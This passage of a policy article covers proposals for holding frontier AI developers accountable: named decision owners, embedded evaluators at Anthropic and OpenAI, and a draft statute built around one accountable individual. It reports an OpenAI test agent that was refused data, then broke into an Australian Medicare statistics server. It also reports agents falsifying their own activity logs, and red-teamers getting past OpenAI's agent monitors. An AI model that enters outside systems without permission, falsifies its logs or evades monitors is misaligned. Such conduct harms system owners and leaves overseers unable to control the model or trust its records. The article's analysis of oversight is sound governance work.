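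One of the paper's three proposed measures is a named owner for every consequential decision, with a record that the developer completes before it acts. If a developer wants to let agents browse the internet, the record would show who supplied the evidence that this was safe, who objected, who decided and whether the developer could still stop and undo it. Later, someone would add what happened. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would read a summary. The summary would leave out the names of people who objected, so that junior staff could speak up safely, but it would name anyone who overrode a warning.

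The second measure is a supervisory team inside each developer, with an employee's access and the power to halt certain actions. All the developers would pay into a common fund for these teams, so none could punish its own supervisors by withholding money. The person with the power to halt actions would not report to the chief executive. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

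Bank supervisors already work roughly this way, but according to the paper, they don't always use their strongest powers. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller steps before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The third measure is to publish how long the developer took to build each new model and how long an independent team took to finish a review agreed in advance. If the review of one model takes four months and the developer builds the next in three, the new model will be ready before the review is finished. The paper calls the unfinished work "review debt". The paper would have each developer announce in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step, and doesn't claim that any ratio between the two times is dangerous.

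### Publication, contract and law

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish information. A company could name its decision owners, keep the records and release the two times next week without anyone's agreement. A later contract would give an outsider the power to stop work. It would take effect only once enough developers had signed, so that none had to slow down alone. Legislation would then add licences, compulsory reporting and penalties, because a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract or move the work abroad.

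A publication rule is attractive because developers can easily comply with it, but that also makes it weak. The paper expects most developers to publish fluent statements that nobody can check, and expects investors to conclude that the problem is under control. It therefore requires a proper answer to include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. OpenAI would meet part of this standard today, since the chair of its safety committee has testified to two formal requests for delay. It would still fall short because the paper requires a named individual rather than a committee.

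Proponents of such a rule acknowledge other limits. Supervisors would depend on developers for information and often for future jobs. A published map of who holds which power would also show outsiders whom to pressure.

Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. Their first request, that developers keep decision records, could create customers for such tools. To support starting with a small step, the paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the engineer's stamp, and finds that almost all began as a single rule. But the authors chose the examples to illustrate their principles, and they say the list is not evidence that any of these mechanisms would work for AI. Cases such as Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX, where investigators established what people with formal authority did with it, provide better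 evidence.

### What the embedded evaluators can do

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to create something like the supervisor. On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with an employee's access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The two companies have since set up quite different arrangements.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the evaluators? | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture in smaller roles so far | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
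| Who pays? | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits would use their own money | Not reported |
| What can they see? | METR sees roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Models, records and staff that OpenAI has agreed to in advance |
| Who controls publication? | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Terms differ; OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence |
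| Can they stop anything? | No such power reported | No such power reported |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the strongest position. Six of its staff have company computers and office space at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and if it removes too much from a report, METR can say so publicly. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs permission to publish.

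Accenture's position is harder to defend. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. The fee may not matter much to a company as large as Accenture, but a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer.

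OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, mainly to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside their models. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this seems like contract work.

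These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI agreed not to hide information merely because it was unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

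None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, a more basic omission that Mowshowitz points out. Transluce hopes to examine in early 2027 how test results affect release decisions, which would come closer to such a check.

Staff may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute may well lead other employees to say less.

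The evaluators have already been useful. METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. One of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research also spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. But if they had found them just before a dangerous test, they could only have asked OpenAI to wait. A nonprofit that uses its own money doesn't depend on the developer for funding, but it still needs the developer's permission to get access.

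### A minimal rule

An evaluator's findings would have more influence if someone at the developer were legally required to answer them before going ahead. A short statute could achieve this with a regulator and one accountable individual at each frontier developer. The time limits below are illustrative.

- Decisions covered: The developer needs her signature before it starts a training run above a set size, puts a new model to work internally, gives agents hacking tools or internet access, or releases a model. Any engineer on duty may stop a test, but only she may restart it. If an agent enters someone else's system without permission, she must see that the owner hears about it within 72 hours of the developer finding out.
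- Qualification: She has experience of running or securing large computer systems, and has passed an exam on containing agents, monitoring them and responding to incidents.
- Appointment: The developer nominates her and enough deputies to keep one on duty at all times. The regulator approves them. They receive fixed salaries and own no shares in the developer.
- Dismissal: The developer needs the regulator's consent, which it can get only for dishonesty, incompetence or neglect. Her refusals stand until a successor has reviewed the evidence and signed.
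- Record: Before each decision she writes down the evidence, the objections, her answers and how the developer could undo the decision. The regulator can read everything, and the public gets a summary.
- Standard of judgement: She must refuse if the developer has not met a written condition, such as having working monitors. Where no condition applies, she must take the care that a competent person would take with the evidence she had or should have asked for.
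- Sanction: The regulator can fine or ban her for neglect, but not merely because something went wrong. A chief executive who proceeds without her signature or hides evidence from her faces a heavier fine and a longer ban.
- Appeal: The developer can challenge a refusal before an independent panel, which must decide within ten working days. The work stays stopped in the meantime. Either side can then go to court, and so can anyone whom the regulator penalises.

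This gives the accountable individual most of what makes the Qualified Person's veto over medicines effective. The written conditions would cover only what engineers already understand, so she would have to show how she reached her judgement on whether a model has goals of its own.

Hiring the accountable individual would be difficult, since her colleagues might own shares worth millions while she could own none. But a developer that commits hundreds of billions of dollars to computing can afford to pay her a very large salary. The regulator would be the more serious expense, since the United States would have to create one. Developers could copy much of the rule in a contract and let an independent body approve the appointments, but that body could not ban anyone from the industry.

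### The Medicare portal breach

The rule is easier to judge against a real case. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to research spending on medicine. The agent tried to get non-public data from an Australian health agency and failed, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It then found a way to run commands on the server of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

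The breach happened between four and five in the morning on 19 June in Australia, which was late morning on a working day in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The company did not discover it for almost eight weeks. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by the following day, during a review of billions of past runs that followed the attack on Hugging Face.

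OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on 10 September by emailing a public inbox for security tips. The agency read the email about 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI said it had spent the time checking and investigating the facts. It later accepted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

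| Date | What OpenAI did | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Before 18 June | It gave the agent a research task and internet access | The accountable individual approves the plan, including what the agent must do when a website refuses it |
| 18 June | It let the test run while the agent broke in | The engineer on duty stops the agent if a monitor raises an alarm |
| 11–12 August | It found and recorded the breach | The accountable individual confirms that an agent entered an outside system without permission |
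| By 15 August | It had not yet told Services Australia | She makes sure that Services Australia has a preliminary warning and a person to call |
| 10 September | It emailed a public inbox | She would already have been sending updates for almost four weeks |

The rule would have done most good at the August deadline. OpenAI could have told Services Australia which server to examine without knowing everything the agent had done. The duty would also have to depend on whether unauthorised entry had occurred, not on how serious the developer thought it was. Services Australia itself at first rated the incident as low-impact, so OpenAI's staff could honestly have done the same.

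The rule looks less useful in the June case. Someone would have had to approve the test, but looking up medical spending sounds harmless, and a competent person might well have signed. If the law had covered only tests of hacking, the test would not have needed approval. The approver might have required the agent to stop whenever a website denied it access, which would probably have ended the run at the first agency, but that condition is much easier to think of after reading about the breach.

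The rule also would not have helped anyone find the breach sooner. The 72 hours start only when the developer knows about a breach, so a company with poor monitoring would face its deadline later than a careful one. The regulator would have to treat weak monitoring as neglect in itself. Nothing in the rule could have fixed the website's flaw or made Australian officials act faster. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach four days later.

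### Decisions made by many people

Several people probably shaped the Medicare test. Someone chose the question, others built the system that gave the agent its tools, and others decided what the monitors should look for. It may seem unfair or even dishonest to name one person as responsible for the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a complex failure will not always trace back to one person.

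But the rule would make her responsible for the decision, not for all its consequences. If she approved the test after engineers falsely told her that the monitors were running, her record would show what she asked and what they answered. At Columbia Gas, a named owner would at least have had to ask what happened to the sensing lines. The record would also give her some protection against being made a scapegoat, provided she wrote it before anyone knew the outcome.

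A developer could still break one dangerous decision into twenty small ones, each too minor to need a signature. An agent might get internet access in March, a password in April and permission to run its own code in May. The paper proposes a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date. It cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, though it calls the survey, which was done for a company that sells control tools, rough. With a register, the accountable individual could judge what the agent could now do, not just the latest change.

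### Competitors and other countries

A developer that holds back a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. An American law would largely remove this problem among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, since it would bind all five. It would not bind a Chinese developer, or anyone abroad who downloads published weights.

Some safety decisions affect a company's competitive position more than others. A company loses almost no ground to a competitor by warning a website's owner within three days or taking an afternoon to check that its monitors work, but it could lose its lead by holding back a finished model for six months. A legislature worried about China could therefore begin with rules on tests, where most of the failures of 2026 happened, along with network access and incident reports, and add rules on releases later.

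Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that buyers and investors will extend the rule. Hospitals could refuse to buy from developers that can't say who checked a model, and insurers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business. They accept that if buyers don't ask, the first developer to comply takes on an expense with no benefit. Cloud providers also seem unlikely to enforce the rule, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested billions in the developers whose computing they would have to cut off.

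In the Medicare case, the victims were in Australia, but the people who could have stopped the agent were not. Australia's government plans its own AI safety law in 2027, according to Information Age. The law could require developers selling in Australia to name a person whom officials can call at any hour. Unless other countries did the same, this would give Australia a contact more than the power to block a developer's decisions.

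International inspection is possible in principle, since the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto missile sites under a 1987 treaty. But missiles are easier to count than experiments inside a data centre, and Amodei himself has called the more ambitious forms of global agreement on AI unlikely.

### Agents that act too fast

An agent can send thousands of requests while an engineer reads one alert. No accountable individual could approve each action, and trying to would make the agent useless. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that letting a system run faster than people can respond is itself a decision, which should require two people's joint approval. Stock exchanges similarly set in advance how far prices can fall before trading stops automatically, so nobody has to decide in a panic.

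The rule can use the same method, with the accountable individual deciding before a test what should stop it and software carrying out the halt. But choosing the trigger is hard. An automatic halt whenever an agent contacts an outside system would have made the Medicare test impossible, because the agent's job was to look things up online. The agent broke in through the same public interface that ordinary visitors use, so a monitor would have had to detect that it was sending the server commands instead of questions.

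Monitors can also fail. OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs in July, and the METR and Redwood testers got past the company's monitors in October. Outside experts also struggle with the volume of material. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

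The reply therefore works for dangers that someone has thought of and a monitor can detect. If an agent deliberately hides what it is doing, the accountable individual's best protection is to have refused it network access from the start. She will refuse more often if the law makes her sign for that access, but her employer will object because each refusal makes the agent less useful.

### Too much power for one person

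The accountable individual might block a model that could help researchers develop a cancer drug. She would be unelected, and she might be mistaken, afraid of a penalty or hostile to the company. Because her identity would be public, a foreign government or a competitor might also try to bribe or threaten her.

Like Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, the accountable individual would be unelected, but her power would be narrower than theirs. They can decide to build and release a model as well as to stop one, while she could not train a model, sell it or choose who used it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare her power to that of the Roman tribunes, who could forbid an action but could not govern. If she refused for a bad reason, the developer could show the panel her written record and get a decision within ten working days.

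If she made the opposite mistake and approved something reckless, it would be harder to correct, because the developer would have no reason to appeal and the people at risk wouldn't know. The regulator should therefore examine a random sample of her approvals, along with any warnings she received and did not act on. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly propose that the supervisor in their scheme record and review its decisions not to intervene.

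Whoever approves and dismisses the accountable individual could also misuse that power. A government could appoint people who block developers it dislikes, or threaten to remove someone who refuses to approve a model it wants. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in February 2026 showed that officials can have their own reasons for wanting a developer to give way. Fixed terms for the panel's members, published reasons and a final appeal to a court would make such interference harder to hide. They would not help much if the evidence was classified and the judge had to rely on the government's description of it.
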